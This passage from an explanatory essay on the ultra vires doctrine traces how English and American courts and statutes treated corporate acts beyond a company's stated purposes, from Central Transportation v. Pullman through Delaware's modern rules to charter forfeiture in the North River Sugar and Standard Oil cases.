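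If the third sister hears about the plan before her sisters sign the lease, she can ask a court for an injunction, as Colman did in 1846. Once they have signed, she cannot stop the company from paying the rent, because section 40 does not allow an injunction against an act the company is already legally obliged to perform. Robson's objection that shareholders cannot watch directors closely enough therefore still applies, but an unauthorised contract that shareholders miss now binds the company.

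She can still hold her sisters responsible. Section 171 requires directors to follow the company's constitution and to use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given. If the nightclub loses £200,000, the company can claim the loss from the two directors. They control the board and are unlikely to have the company sue them, but the third sister can ask a court for permission to bring the claim on the company's behalf. A court may also ban a director from running companies. In *Re Samuel Sherman plc* (1991), a judge did so partly because the director had spent the company's money outside its objects.

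The shareholders can forgive the breach by an ordinary majority, but the 2006 Act excludes the votes of the directors responsible and of people connected with them. Connected people include parents, children and spouses but not sisters, so only the third sister's vote would count here, unless other family members also held shares.

The result is different if one of the directors owns the nightclub building. Section 41 lets the company cancel a contract that exceeds the directors' powers when the other party is one of its directors or someone connected with one. The company can also make the directors hand over any profit and cover its losses. It may lose the right to cancel, for example if an innocent buyer has since acquired the building.

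Finally, the two directors could have asked the shareholders to remove the restriction before they signed anything. This requires a special resolution, and the change takes effect only when the registrar records it. The two sisters held exactly three-quarters of the shares, so they could have passed the resolution without the third sister. To veto any change of business, she would have needed a few more shares or an article that could be altered only with her consent.

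## Why did American courts stop enforcing purpose limits?

American courts never agreed on a single ultra vires rule. By the 1890s the U.S. Supreme Court was as strict as the House of Lords had been in *Ashbury*, while New York's highest court often enforced contracts outside a company's charter once one side had performed. State judges therefore dismantled much of the doctrine decades before legislatures acted.

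### A 99-year lease of sleeping cars

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the leading statement of the strict rule in *Central Transportation Co. v. Pullman's Palace Car Co.* (1891). Central ran sleeping cars on railways in the eastern states. It had incorporated in 1862 under Pennsylvania's general laws for manufacturers, to carry passengers in cars that it built and owned. On 9 February 1870 the legislature extended its charter by 99 years and let it lease or transfer its "railway cars and other personal property" to other corporations. Eight days later Central leased almost everything it had to Pullman, which ran the same kind of business in the West. Pullman got 119 cars, contracts with sixteen railway companies, and Central's patents for 99 years, at $264,000 a year. Central also promised to stay out of the sleeping-car business.

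Pullman paid rent for fifteen years, then stopped after the two companies disagreed over whether Pullman could end the lease or reduce the rent. Central sued for $198,000, and Pullman replied that Central had never had the power to grant the lease.

The Court agreed with Pullman. It accepted that an ordinary manufacturer could lease out all its property, but held that Central, which carried passengers, owed the public this service in return for its charter. Central could not hand the duty to another company without the legislature's consent. Central's lawyer argued that the 1870 act gave that consent and had probably been passed with this lease in mind. The Court read the act as confirming only that Central could keep hiring out cars in the usual way. It thought the legislature was unlikely to have extended Central's existence by 99 years so that it could stop work at once and collect rent.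 Any doubt about the act's wording counted against Central, because courts presumed that a company seeking a grant had drafted it.

Central also argued that Pullman had used the cars and should pay for them. This argument relied on estoppel, a rule that stops a party from denying something it led another to rely on. The Court held that estoppel could not give a corporation a power that the legislature had withheld. It allowed estoppel where a corporation had the power but skipped a formality, because the corporation could have complied.

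The U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons for voiding Central's lease to Pullman. People dealing with a corporation had to take notice of its legal limits, shareholders should not bear risks they had never accepted, and "above all" the public had an interest in corporations keeping within their powers. The last reason is hard to reconcile with the result, because Central's contracts with the railways had expired by 1882, and voiding the lease mainly saved Pullman the rent without bringing back a second sleeping-car company.

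### What Pullman had to pay back

Pullman had weakened its position in 1887, when it asked a federal court to stop Central from bringing more suits for rent. It told the court that the lease was void and offered to return Central's property or pay for it. After defeating Central's rent claim in 1891, Pullman tried to withdraw its 1887 case. The court refused and let Central claim what Pullman had offered.

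The cars could no longer be separated from Pullman's own business, so the lower court had to value them. It used Central's share price in 1870, which gave $2,552,000, or $4,235,044 with interest. In *Pullman's Palace Car Company v. Central Transportation Company* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court cut the sum before interest to $727,846.50, which covered the cars, their equipment and $17,000 in cash from Central. Central got nothing for its patents or railway contracts. These had expired, and the rent had already covered their use. It also got nothing for Pullman's earnings or the loss of its own business, because those claims would have depended on the void lease. Justice White dissented and would have upheld the larger award.

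The Court's award was less than three years' rent, on a lease that had 84 years to run. But the Court did not reopen the first fifteen years, so Central kept the $3.96 million Pullman had already paid. A void contract therefore worked for as long as both companies went along with it. Either could abandon the contract when it no longer suited them, provided they returned the other's property or paid for it. The rule still hurt the company that wanted to continue, since most of the value of a going business is not in its physical property.

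### The railway's seaside hotel

Courts could avoid the strict rule by finding that a contract was within a company's implied powers. In July 1888 a small Florida railway leased the San Diego Hotel, where its line ended at the sea, for two years at $800 a year, and promised to insure it for $6,000. The railway never insured the hotel, which burned down in November 1889. The owners sued for the insurance money and some unpaid rent. The company replied that its president had no authority to sign the lease, that insurance had been impossible to get, and that a railway had no power to run a hotel.

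A jury awarded the owners $6,798.70, and the company lost its appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Jackson &c. Ry. & Nav. Co. v. Hooper* (1896). The Court said it was following the rule in *Central Transportation*. It added that a corporation could also do things incidental to its main business, including whatever became "necessary, expedient, or profitable" in managing its property. No law prohibited a railway from keeping a summer hotel at its terminus, so the lease was valid.

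The directors in *Colman* had made a similar argument for steamships fifty years earlier and lost. The judges in the Florida case may have been more generous about what a railway needs because the company was trying to escape a debt, whereas the *Colman* directors were trying to commit shareholders' money to a new venture. Later in 1896 the U.S. Supreme Court applied Lord Selborne's test from *Great Eastern* to an agreement between two railways.

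Implied powers could not have validated Central's lease. A hotel may help a railway carry passengers, but Central had promised to leave the sleeping-car business for 99 years, which could not help it run sleeping cars.

### Locks from a gunmaker

The Whitney Arms Company, a gunmaker, made railway locks for the American Seal Lock Company, which did not pay. New York law made the trustees of a manufacturing company personally liable for its debts if it failed to publish a proper annual report, so Whitney sued Seal Lock's trustees. They argued that there was no debt, because Whitney had no power to make locks.

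In *Whitney Arms Co. v. Barlow* (1875), Judge Allen accepted that making locks fell outside Whitney's corporate purposes, express or implied. But Whitney had delivered the locks, and the buyer, Seal Lock, had taken them. Allen held that a buyer who has received goods cannot refuse to pay because the seller lacked the power to make them. Likewise, a corporation that has received what it bargained for cannot use its own lack of power as a defense. The limits on Whitney's purposes protected its shareholders, whose money had gone into the locks, so making the buyer pay would help to restore that money.

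Allen thought courts would probably still enforce the limit in other kinds of suit. Shareholders could ask a court to stop the company from spending money outside its purposes, and the state could try to annul the charter. A court could also refuse to enforce a contract that neither side had begun to perform, because cancelling it would leave both sides where they started.

Whitney lost its judgment because the court found Seal Lock's report for 1872 adequate and ordered a new trial. Allen's discussion of ultra vires was therefore guidance for that trial, but it followed earlier New York decisions. *De Groff v. American Linen Thread Company* (1860) did not allow a company to use the defence after it had received the whole benefit of a contract. In the same year, *Bissell v. Michigan Southern & Northern Indiana Railroad Companies* rejected the theory that a corporation cannot act outside its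 charter at all, a theory that credited corporations with "a degree of perfection that belongs to no earthly existence".

A New York court later applied estoppel to a lease much like Central's. A gas company in Bath, Maine, leased its works and franchise to the United Gas, Fuel and Light Company for 25 years at $2,500 a year, without the legislature's authorisation. Claffy had guaranteed United Gas's obligations, and when the Bath company sued him, he argued that the lease was void. In *Bath Gas Light Co. v. Claffy* (1896), Chief Judge Andrews wrote that a special law had created the Bath company to light the city's streets and buildings, so it owed the public a service, as Central had. The court still held Claffy liable for the overdue rent. At a later stage of the case in 1897, Judge Bartlett explained that this was because United Gas had occupied and enjoyed the property.

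The Bath company was fortunate to sue in New York. Carpenter's list of strict decisions includes an 1893 Maine case in which another gas company failed to recover on its lease to United Gas.

### How far had the contract gone?

Under the New York approach, the result depended on how much of the contract each side had performed. Suppose a hat company with no power to own ships agrees to buy one. For this contract, the table compares the federal courts' strict rule with the rule in states that followed New York.

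| Stage of the contract | Strict rule | New York's view |
|---|---|---|
| No ship delivered, no money paid | Neither side can enforce it | Neither side can enforce it |
| Ship delivered but not paid for | The seller cannot claim the price, but can recover the ship or its value | The seller can claim the price |
| Ship delivered and paid for | Courts generally leave things as they are | The sale stands |

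Courts following either approach generally would not enforce an ultra vires contract that nobody had performed. In *Insulated Wire & Cable Co. v. Mayor, etc., of Baltimore* (1896), a company sued over an unperformed contract, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the defendant argue that the company had no power to make it. Carpenter found only one state, Kansas, where a court had clearly held such a contract valid.

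When only one side had performed a contract, New York's rule depended on the other side having received a benefit. This worked well for locks and gas but less well for guarantees. If the hat company guaranteed a brewery's loan, the bank would pay the money to the brewery, and the hat company would receive nothing it ought to pay for, even though the bank had lent in reliance on the guarantee.

### Writing the limit away

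Founders could also try to avoid the problem by claiming every power they might want. An Oregon statute let people incorporate for "any lawful enterprise, business, pursuit or occupation". One railway company listed leasing out its line among the objects in its articles, and then leased it for 96 years. In 1889 the U.S. Supreme Court held the lease void. Oregon's general words covered building a railway, but the Court required express authority from the legislature to lease one out, and founders could not give themselves that authority in the articles. The Court was especially suspicious of articles drafted under a general law, because nobody acting for the public had checked them.

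Ordinary businesses did not face this obstacle. A hat company owed the public no particular service, so once its state allowed incorporation for any lawful business, it could list ships, hotels and banking supplies among its purposes. Under Delaware's statute, founders now need only state that the company will engage in "any lawful act or activity" for which corporations may be formed. A company with that clause can buy a ship without relying on implied powers or estoppel.

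### The case for abolition

Older companies still had narrow purpose clauses, and lawyers could not easily predict how a court would treat them. In the *Yale Law Journal* in 1923, Carpenter called for an end to the doctrine. He quoted a judge who had found American law on the subject in "a state of hopeless and inextricable confusion".

His best evidence came from the strict courts themselves. If a corporation cannot act beyond its powers, it should be unable to take land that it has no power to own. Yet these courts protected its title against everyone except the state. They also enforced mortgages that a company had no power to accept, and allowed unauthorised businesses to be taxed. But a national bank that bought shares without authority could escape the extra liability that a statute placed on shareholders, and one federal court let a bank escape even though it had collected the dividends.

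Carpenter's examples show that judges would not accept all the consequences of the theory of limited capacity, but they are weaker evidence against purpose limits themselves. Carpenter acknowledged that the decisions were easier to classify in states that treated a corporation as able to act beyond its purposes but forbidden to do so. Those states still enforced the purpose clause when a contract had not been performed.

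Two other scholars, Henry Ballantine and Robert Stevens, each published proposals for revising the doctrine in 1927, and some states began to change their statutes at about that time. The most influential text was the Model Business Corporation Act, which a committee of the American Bar Association published in 1950 for states to copy. Under the Act, a corporation's lack of power does not make its act or transfer of property invalid. Texas adopted the same rule in 1955, now section 20.002 of its Business Organizations Code, and Delaware followed in 1967 with section 124 of its General Corporation Law. This rule goes further than New York's estoppel rule because it covers contracts that nobody has begun to perform.

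The statutes still allow three kinds of suit over acts outside a company's stated purposes, including one by shareholders. If a Delaware company's charter limits it to making valves and its directors sign a contract to buy a hotel, neither the company nor the seller can use the charter to back out, but a shareholder can ask a court to stop the purchase. The court can cancel the contract if that would be fair and everyone who signed it is a party to the case. It can compensate the seller for losses, but not for expected profit.

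If the company completes the purchase and the hotel fails, the company can sue the officers or directors responsible. Shareholders or a receiver can bring this claim on its behalf. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the unauthorised business or dissolve the company. Texas also lets its attorney general force a corporation to dispose of land it holds in violation of state law.

The shareholder's suit is stronger than its English equivalent. Under English law, the third sister in the bakery company could not stop the nightclub lease once her sisters had signed it, but a Delaware court could still have cancelled it if it found that fair. In *Goodman v. Ladd Estate Co.* (1967), Oregon's Supreme Court applied a similar statute and refused to cancel an ultra vires guarantee for shareholders whose predecessors had gone along with it.

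### $1,500 for Princeton

Corporate gifts remained a common subject of ultra vires disputes after most contracts were safe from such challenges. In 1951 the board of the A. P. Smith Manufacturing Company, a New Jersey maker of valves and fire hydrants, voted to give $1,500 to Princeton University. Some shareholders objected that the company's 1896 certificate of incorporation gave it no power to make the gift, so the company asked a court to decide.

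In *A.P. Smith Manufacturing Co. v. Barlow* (1953), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a company's gift to Princeton as an exercise of implied power. The company's president had testified that such gifts brought goodwill and that business needed colleges to train its future staff. The court also relied on state statutes, the earliest from 1930, that encouraged corporate giving. The shareholders argued that these statutes could not change the charter of a company formed in 1896, but New Jersey had reserved the right to amend its charters. The court noted that the gift was modest and that nobody had suggested Princeton was a pet charity of the directors.

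Brunner Mond's gift was meant to train chemists, whom a chemical company needs, but a hydrant maker could expect very little from giving $1,500 to Princeton. If that gift was incidental to its business, almost any reasonable gift to a university would be. Corporations now rarely need to argue that a gift is incidental, because legislatures have since given them an express power to donate. A shareholder who challenges a gift today usually has to argue that the directors misused that power, for instance by giving far too much or by favouring themselves.

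### Does "lawful" still limit a company?

The one restriction left in the standard modern clause is that a company's purposes must be lawful. In *Ultra Vires Lives!* (2001), the law professor Kent Greenfield argues that a company formed for lawful purposes has no power to break the law, so its illegal acts are ultra vires. On this view, the canal company that sent men to wreck a rival's wharf would have both committed a crime and exceeded its charter.

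This matters because the statutes preserve some suits. Suppose a company can save $10 million by dumping waste in a river, and expects to pay $2 million in fines. On Greenfield's view, a shareholder could ask a court to stop the dumping, the company could recover its losses from the directors, and the attorney general could seek to dissolve the company. The directors could not defend the plan by showing that it was profitable. Greenfield thinks the people with a stake in a company, including its shareholders, its workers and the public, have good reason to want such a rule.

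One objection to Greenfield's argument is that "lawful" describes the kind of business a company may enter, not every act it commits in running that business. A haulage company is in a lawful business even when its drivers speed. Delaware's phrase "any lawful act or activity" supports Greenfield better than the Model Act's "any lawful business", since dumping waste is plainly an act. But the Delaware clause then refers to activities for which corporations may be organised, which sounds more like a list of permitted businesses.

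The argument also seems too broad. If every illegal act is ultra vires, a delivery firm exceeds its powers each time one of its vans parks illegally. A judge would not dissolve the firm for that and could also refuse an injunction, but those decisions would depend mainly on how serious the offence was, and the charter would add little.

A different criticism comes from the economic analysis of law. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1982 that managers have no general duty to obey economic regulations when breaking them is profitable, because the penalty already reflects the harm. A further sanction under the charter would then deter too much. This argument assumes that legislatures set penalties accurately and that offenders usually get caught. The factory in the example expects to save five times what it will pay, regardless of how much its waste damages the river.

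Delaware's courts have reached much of Greenfield's result through the duty of loyalty. They treat directors who knowingly make a company break the law as disloyal to it, even if the directors meant to increase its profits. In a 2011 case about the mining company Massey Energy, the judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Under this approach a shareholder generally has to show that the directors acted in bad faith. A claim that the act itself was ultra vires might avoid that requirement, particularly if the shareholder only wants to stop the act.

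## Who gained and who lost when purpose limits were enforced?

Judges and lawyers usually said that purpose limits protected shareholders, creditors, customers who depended on the company's service, and the public. Goldenberg thought there were only two strong reasons for the ultra vires doctrine, protecting shareholders and protecting people who dealt with the company. Like Lord Parker in *Cotman v Brougham*, he noticed that these two groups have conflicting interests.

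### What each group got from a void contract

Suppose a railway company agrees to buy a steamship for £40,000, and the price of ships then halves. If the contract is void, the shareholders avoid a £20,000 loss. Directors' duties now provide much of this protection, because directors who exceed the company's constitution may have to repay what it loses, if they can afford to. Investors can also protect themselves by diversifying. Someone with a twentieth of her savings in each of twenty companies loses at most 5 per cent of her savings if one of them fails, though diversification doesn't help if directors everywhere waste money.

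Creditors gained mainly at one another's expense. Suppose a gown company fails with £60,000 left. It owes a bank £60,000 for its gown business and several suppliers £40,000 for an unauthorised panel business. If all the debts are valid, every creditor gets 60p in the pound, so the bank receives £36,000 and the suppliers £24,000. If the panel contracts are void and the suppliers have no other remedy, the bank gets the whole £60,000, including the £24,000 that would have gone to the suppliers. By then it is too late to prevent the company's losses on panels.

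The bank could not have stopped the panel business while the company was solvent. It also could not sue the directors, because, as Goldenberg explains, they owed their duties to the company and not to its creditors. Lenders now rely on covenants, which are promises in the loan agreement that can forbid the borrower to change its business and let the lender demand early repayment if it does. Small suppliers rarely have the bargaining power to get such promises.

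Customers of a local monopoly wanted the service to continue, so a farmer beside a canal benefited if a court stopped the canal company from leasing out the canal or spending the repair money on a hotel. But voiding those contracts could not make the company dredge the canal or lower its tolls. Rate regulation dealt with prices directly. In 1887, for example, Congress required interstate railway charges to be reasonable and created a commission to hear complaints.

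For the public, purpose limits restricted the scale and range of what corporations did, according to Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021) in *Should Corporations have a Purpose?* They quote an 1879 U.S. Supreme Court case about a railroad lease, which described acts beyond those limits as contrary to "the relations which the charter has arranged between the corporation and the community". Antitrust law, beginning federally with the Sherman Act of 1890, took over part of this job. But it covers harm to competition, and a company can enter dozens of unrelated industries without causing such harm, so nothing replaced the purpose clause's limit on the range of a company's business.

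Goldenberg doubted that the public gained much from letting companies escape their contracts. The public would gain if the risk of void contracts kept companies out of businesses they should not enter, but that effect is hard to measure because ventures that never started leave few records.

### When is it worth checking?

Constructive notice put the risk of an unauthorised contract on outsiders, who could reduce it by reading the company's objects. Checking pays when the chance that the contract is outside the objects, multiplied by the loss if it is, exceeds the cost of the check:

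*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one contract in 500 is outside the company's objects, and sending someone to the registry to read the memorandum costs £50. Checking is then worthwhile only if the possible loss is more than £25,000, because a 1-in-500 chance of losing £25,000 is an expected loss of £50.

| Contract | Loss if the contract is void | Expected loss without a check | Is a £50 check worthwhile? |
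|---|---|---|---|
| Coke for a factory | £1,000 | £2 | No |
| Machinery | £25,000 | £50 | Makes no difference |
| Bank loan | £1,000,000 | £2,000 | Yes |

The coke supplier is right not to check the company's documents. If 500 suppliers each spent £50 checking a £1,000 order, they would spend £25,000 in total to avoid a single loss of £1,000. A bank arranging a large loan has a much better reason to check, and it may already be paying a solicitor to read the documents.

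The chance of a problem also depends on what the outsider knows. If the fuel merchant in *Jon Beauforte* had known that his panel-making customer was also a dressmaker, he might have estimated a one in ten chance that its new business was unauthorised. A £50 check would then have been worthwhile if he stood to lose more than £500. But he had seen only the company's notepaper, so he had no particular reason to be suspicious.

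Two complications make checking less attractive. Companies pay for most unauthorised purchases without argument, so the outsider loses only if the company or its liquidator refuses. If that happens in one case in five, the £25,000 threshold for checking rises to £125,000. Reading the objects also may not settle the question, since even judges disagreed about which activities were incidental to a railway. If checking catches only half the problems, the threshold doubles to £250,000.

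All these figures are invented, and law reports cannot supply real ones because they cover only disputed contracts. Checking that meets the condition is also worthwhile for the outsider, but may not be for everyone together. If a careful bank refuses a loan and a careless one grants it, the check has only changed who bears the loss. Checking has a wider benefit if it stops a bad venture.

### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply?

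*Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2004) models a similar problem in the law of agency, where an employee makes a contract that his employer never authorised. In the model, both the employer and the outsider can make such mistakes less likely by taking care, at some cost to themselves. The outsider has no reason to be careful if the contract always binds the employer, and the employer has none if it never does. Splitting the loss gives both of them some reason to be careful, but not enough.

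Rasmusen applies a principle from accident law and puts the loss on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. This is usually the employer, who chooses, instructs and can dismiss the employee, and who can spread the cost of supervision over many transactions.

The same reasoning applies fairly well to a company that goes outside its objects. The directors can read the memorandum once before they start making panels, whereas forty suppliers would each have to read it. Shareholders in a large company may have little control over the directors, but unlike the coke supplier, they can at least vote them out. However, an employer's instructions are often private, while a company's objects were on a public register, so outsiders could check them more easily than most of the limits Rasmusen discusses.

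Some checks on a representative's authority also bother the other party. Rasmusen describes a 1989 case in which Antigua's ambassador to the United Nations had borrowed $250,000 from a bank, supposedly to refurbish the embassy, and invested it in a casino. The court thought Antigua might have to repay the loan, depending on whether the bank should have known that the ambassador lacked authority. A dissenting judge did not think banks should have to ask about an ambassador's authority, because foreign governments would resent the question.

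Avoiding the strict ultra vires rule by contract, as people often do with other legal rules, was difficult because the outsider had to negotiate with the very people who were exceeding their powers. The coke supplier could not even rely on the company's promise that the purchase was within its objects, because a company could not make an ultra vires contract binding by promising that it was valid. He could ask for cash or a director's personal guarantee, but he might lose the order to a competitor who did not ask.

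As with Pullman's lease, the strict rule also let a company drop a contract that no longer suited it. In *Machray's Department Store v Zionist Labor Organization*, a 1966 Manitoba case that Goldenberg describes, an organisation agreed to buy land and then escaped the purchase because it had no capacity to buy land. Suppose the agreed price is $100,000. The buyer can complete the purchase and keep the gain if the land's value rises to $120,000, or walk away and leave the seller with the loss if it falls to $80,000. The seller might be able to walk away too, but the buyer is more likely to know about its own limits. In New York, estoppel reduced this problem once one side had performed.

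### Do outsiders make good monitors?

A defender of the strict rule can reply that outsiders should have a reason to check a company's objects. A bank that might lose a million pounds will read them and ask why a company set up to serve festival visitors wants money for pigs. Its questions protect shareholders who know nothing about the plan. On this view, an occasional careless lender's loss is justified because the risk of such a loss makes all lenders careful.

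A 1982 case that Rasmusen discusses gives some idea of how lenders behave. Kraft, the treasurer of Anaconda, was secretly working with a businessman named Reisini. Without authority, Kraft guaranteed in Anaconda's name a loan from General Overseas Films to one of Reisini's companies. General Overseas Films could not make Anaconda pay, because guaranteeing such loans was outside Anaconda's usual business. Kraft also fooled six banks, even though they had taken more precautions and asked for more explanation of Anaconda's interest in the deals. Their cases settled, so no court decided whether the extra care entitled them to payment.

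The banks asked questions, as the monitoring argument predicts, but this did not stop the fraud. More questions might not have helped, because Kraft was the person at Anaconda who confirmed what its officers were authorised to do. Other lenders had better information and still lost. The bank in *Introductions* had the company's memorandum but lent it money for pig breeding, and in the English swaps litigation banks lost on contracts that local councils had no power to make.

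These cases probably understate how well lenders monitored companies. A bank that read the objects clause, saw a problem and refused the loan had nothing to sue over, so the law reports don't record its success. The argument that void contracts produce useful monitoring remains mostly theoretical. It is also much stronger for banks than for coke suppliers, but the constructive notice rule treated both alike.

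### Shareholders who used the canal

A farmer who bought turnpike shares to get his crops to market wanted a road, but the economic case against purpose limits usually assumes that shareholders want profit. Hansmann and Pargendler (2013) write in *The Evolution of Shareholder Voting Rights* that early corporations had "much the character of consumer cooperatives". Suppose a farmer owns £100 of shares in a canal company and saves £60 a year by sending his grain by water. The directors neglect the canal and put its repair money into a bank, which raises his yearly dividend from £5 to £10. If he has to go back to using the road, he is £55 a year worse off, while an investor in a distant city with the same shares is £5 a year better off.

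A purpose clause therefore protected the farmer even against a profitable change of business. Directors' duties would protect him less well if they only required directors to make money for the company.

Hansmann and Pargendler mainly study voting. Many nineteenth-century corporations restricted the votes of large shareholders, for instance by capping the number one person could cast. Historians have generally explained this as protection for small investors at a time when the law gave them little. In *A New View of Shareholder Voting in the Nineteenth Century*, a companion study of England and France, Pargendler and Hansmann (2013) object that this does not explain why the restrictions varied by industry and pattern of ownership, or why they later disappeared. Customers had a different reason to want a voting cap, which made it harder for one large shareholder to take control of a canal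 and raise the tolls.

The variation between industries is evidence about voting rules, so applying the explanation to ultra vires requires a further inference. That inference is reasonable for canals, turnpikes and local banks. It is weaker for *Ashbury*, where the House of Lords applied its strictest rule to a manufacturer of railway carriages, whose shareholders are unlikely to have been its main customers. The theory is also better at explaining why the farmer would want an injunction than why an innocent contractor should go unpaid.

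Hansmann and Pargendler date the separation of owners from customers to the late nineteenth century, when American purpose clauses also became broader. The broader clauses were not the only cause of the separation.

### Purpose as a voluntary commitment

A company might still want to limit itself even if the law does not require it to. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon see purpose as something a company can choose, and reject it as a legal tool for controlling managers or promoting other people's interests over those of shareholders. In their view, a chosen purpose lets investors, workers and others know what they are joining and when they need to protect themselves by contract or regulation. To do this, the purpose has to give concrete guidance and rule some things out.

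Their example is Dick's Sporting Goods, an American retailer that stopped selling guns in some of its shops after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Its chief executive expected the decision to cost $250 million in revenue, yet no shareholder challenged it. A purpose clause that barred gun sales would have settled the question, but one that told the directors to consider their customers would not have, because some customers wanted to buy guns and others wanted the company to stop selling them.

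Few companies write binding limits like this into their charters. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon believe that an ordinary corporation could make an enforceable commitment in its charter to put workers or society first, but they found none that had done so. This is some of the best evidence available on how much companies value purpose limits when they are free to choose them. The rarity of such limits may partly reflect what directors want, since the board has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. But founders can write a limit into the first charter, before there are any outside shareholders to persuade, and they seldom do.

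A company can limit its business without making contracts outside that limit void. Goldenberg (1975), in *The Company Law Committee Recommendations on Ultra Vires*, reports that a committee in Alberta recommended abolishing the doctrine for both shareholders and outsiders, and no longer requiring companies to file an objects clause. A company could still restrict its own business. If such a restriction binds only the directors, the company can commit to it without leaving the coke supplier unpaid, although a bank then has less reason to read the restriction.

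Some American companies now make a broader commitment by becoming public benefit corporations, whose charters state a public benefit they will pursue alongside profit. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon point out that most of the statutes that allow this let only shareholders enforce the commitment. A customer who owns no shares generally cannot hold such a company to its purpose, whereas the farmer could go to court over the canal because he owned shares in it.

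## When could a state take a charter away?

A shareholder who objected to an ultra vires contract could ask a court to stop or cancel it. The state could ask a court to revoke the company's charter. It usually did so through quo warranto (Latin for "by what authority"), a proceeding that required a corporation to justify the powers it was using.

*Paxton v. Annunciation House, Inc.* (2025), a Texas Supreme Court opinion by Justice Young, traces the procedure to the thirteenth century, when Edward I sent officials to find barons who were exercising royal rights or collecting royal profits. A baron who could not prove his right, or who had misused or neglected it, could lose it. Lawyers later applied the same reasoning to corporations, because only the sovereign could grant the privilege of incorporation. Justice Story of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 1815 that every corporation held its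 charter on the "tacit condition" that it could lose the charter through misuse or neglect.

### From petition to judgment

In Texas, only the attorney general can bring quo warranto over a company's misconduct. A competitor or customer can only complain to him. The state's constitution of 1876 directs him to seek forfeiture of a charter "whenever sufficient cause exists". One delegate to the constitutional convention feared that this would give the attorney general too much work.

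The attorney general first asks a judge for permission to file the case. No evidence is needed at this stage, because the judge assumes the accusations are true and considers only whether they would justify the case. The judge can refuse if the law does not prohibit what the company allegedly did. If the judge grants permission, an ordinary civil lawsuit begins, and the attorney general has to prove the accusations.

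The traditional grounds for taking a charter away are non-use and misuse. A canal company that never digs its canal is guilty of non-use. The state did not have to prove a bad motive, according to *People v. Buffalo Stone Cement Co* (1892), a New York decision that relied on an earlier case about a badly built turnpike. Non-use largely disappeared as a ground once companies had general purposes, because a company chartered for any lawful business has no specific project it must carry out.

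Misuse means exceeding the charter or breaking the law. Young found that since the late nineteenth century, other states' supreme courts had unanimously accepted that a crime could count as an exercise of power the law had not granted. This supports Greenfield's view that a company's illegal acts are ultra vires, at least when the state sues.

A court that finds misuse can order the company to give up one practice and let the rest of its business continue, or it can dissolve the company. If another state chartered the company, the court can bar it from doing business locally but cannot dissolve it.

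### What happened to the property?

Under the old common law, a dissolved corporation's land went back to whoever had given it, and its debts disappeared. This rule would have left lenders to a dissolved railway unable to collect, so American courts and legislatures replaced it for business companies. In a Minnesota case, the federal judge Nelson relied on a statute that let a corporation continue after its charter was annulled so that it could wind up its affairs.

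Today a receiver or the directors typically sell the property, pay the creditors and divide anything left among the shareholders. Employees can claim unpaid wages but have no right to keep their jobs, so they depend on somebody buying the business and hiring them.

### The sugar refinery that had already closed

In 1887 the North River Sugar Refining Company of New York joined a trust with sixteen other refining companies. A board of eleven men held the companies' shares as trustees.

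North River's shareholders voted unanimously in April to join the trust, and the company's secretary signed the agreement in September. In November the shareholders voted to withdraw, denying that anyone had signed. Three weeks later they sold all their shares for $325,000 to John Searles, an officer of another refinery in the trust. The trust's board took the shares from him in exchange for trust certificates with a face value of $700,000, less 15 per cent that it kept. The board then chose new directors for North River, and the company stopped refining sugar.

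New York sued to dissolve the North River Sugar Refining Company. The company's lawyers replied that it had done nothing, because only its shareholders had made a deal. Judge Finch rejected this argument for New York's highest court in *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co* (1890). He reasoned that when all the shareholders and directors act together to change how a company works, the company has acted. The directors could also have refused to register the new owners of the shares.

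Finch required the state to prove that the company had exceeded or abused its powers and that this harmed or threatened the public. He called dissolution a judgment of "corporate death" and thought a merely formal breach could not justify it. North River had surrendered its independence to a board that had no charter and joined what amounted to a partnership of corporations, which the law did not allow. The court upheld the forfeiture without deciding whether the trust was an unlawful monopoly.

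After the trial judge ordered the forfeiture in January 1889, *American Trade Trusts*, a newspaper report from New York, called the ruling a "death blow" to the trust system. The ruling did help end trusts of this kind. But in January 1891 the sugar refiners formed the American Sugar Refining Company in New Jersey and put the trust's refineries into it. The next year the company bought four competitors in Philadelphia, which gave it nearly all the refining capacity in the country. The federal government sued to undo the purchases and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1895.

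This outcome defied Finch's judgment less than it seems to. He had pointed out that New York law already let manufacturers merge into one corporation, with capital limited to the fair value of what it took over. He objected to a combination that no state supervised. The refiners became one corporation but chose New Jersey to supervise it, and customers still had to buy most of their sugar from one seller.

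The judgment itself cost the refiners very little, because North River had stopped work and the trust's other refineries kept running.

### Standard Oil keeps its charter

Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, brought a similar case against the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1890. Ida Tarbell's chapter *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, on The Observatory, describes how Marcus Hanna, an influential Ohio businessman, and others tried to persuade Watson not to pursue it.

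In *State v. Standard Oil Co* (1892), nine trustees with their main office in New York City held 34,993 of the Ohio company's 35,000 shares, and its directors held the other seven. The company argued, as North River had, that its shareholders had signed the trust agreement as individuals. Judge Minshall held that courts should ignore a corporation's separate personality when people use it to hide what the corporation is doing. The agreement put the company under outside control, and its purpose was to create a monopoly.

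The company's defenders said the trust had made oil better and cheaper. Minshall accepted that this might be true, but he thought the law should consider what monopolies usually do. He quoted a Michigan judge who had answered the same defence from a match company by saying that a monopoly that has lowered its prices can raise them whenever it likes.

Standard Oil kept its charter because Ohio sued too late. State law required a suit for forfeiture within five years of the wrongful act, and the trust agreement dated from 1882. Attorney General Watson said that the state had not learned of the agreement until late 1889, but the court held that this made no difference. Suits over the exercise of a particular power had a twenty-year limit, so the court ordered the company out of the agreement and barred it from paying dividends to the trustees or letting them vote in its elections.

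The trust announced its dissolution that March, but the same men kept control because they had large holdings and the trustees were slow to distribute the shares. Another Ohio attorney general, Frank Monnett, accused the company of contempt of court in 1897. While he was pursuing the case, the owners reorganised, and in 1899 Standard Oil of New Jersey became the holding company for the whole group.

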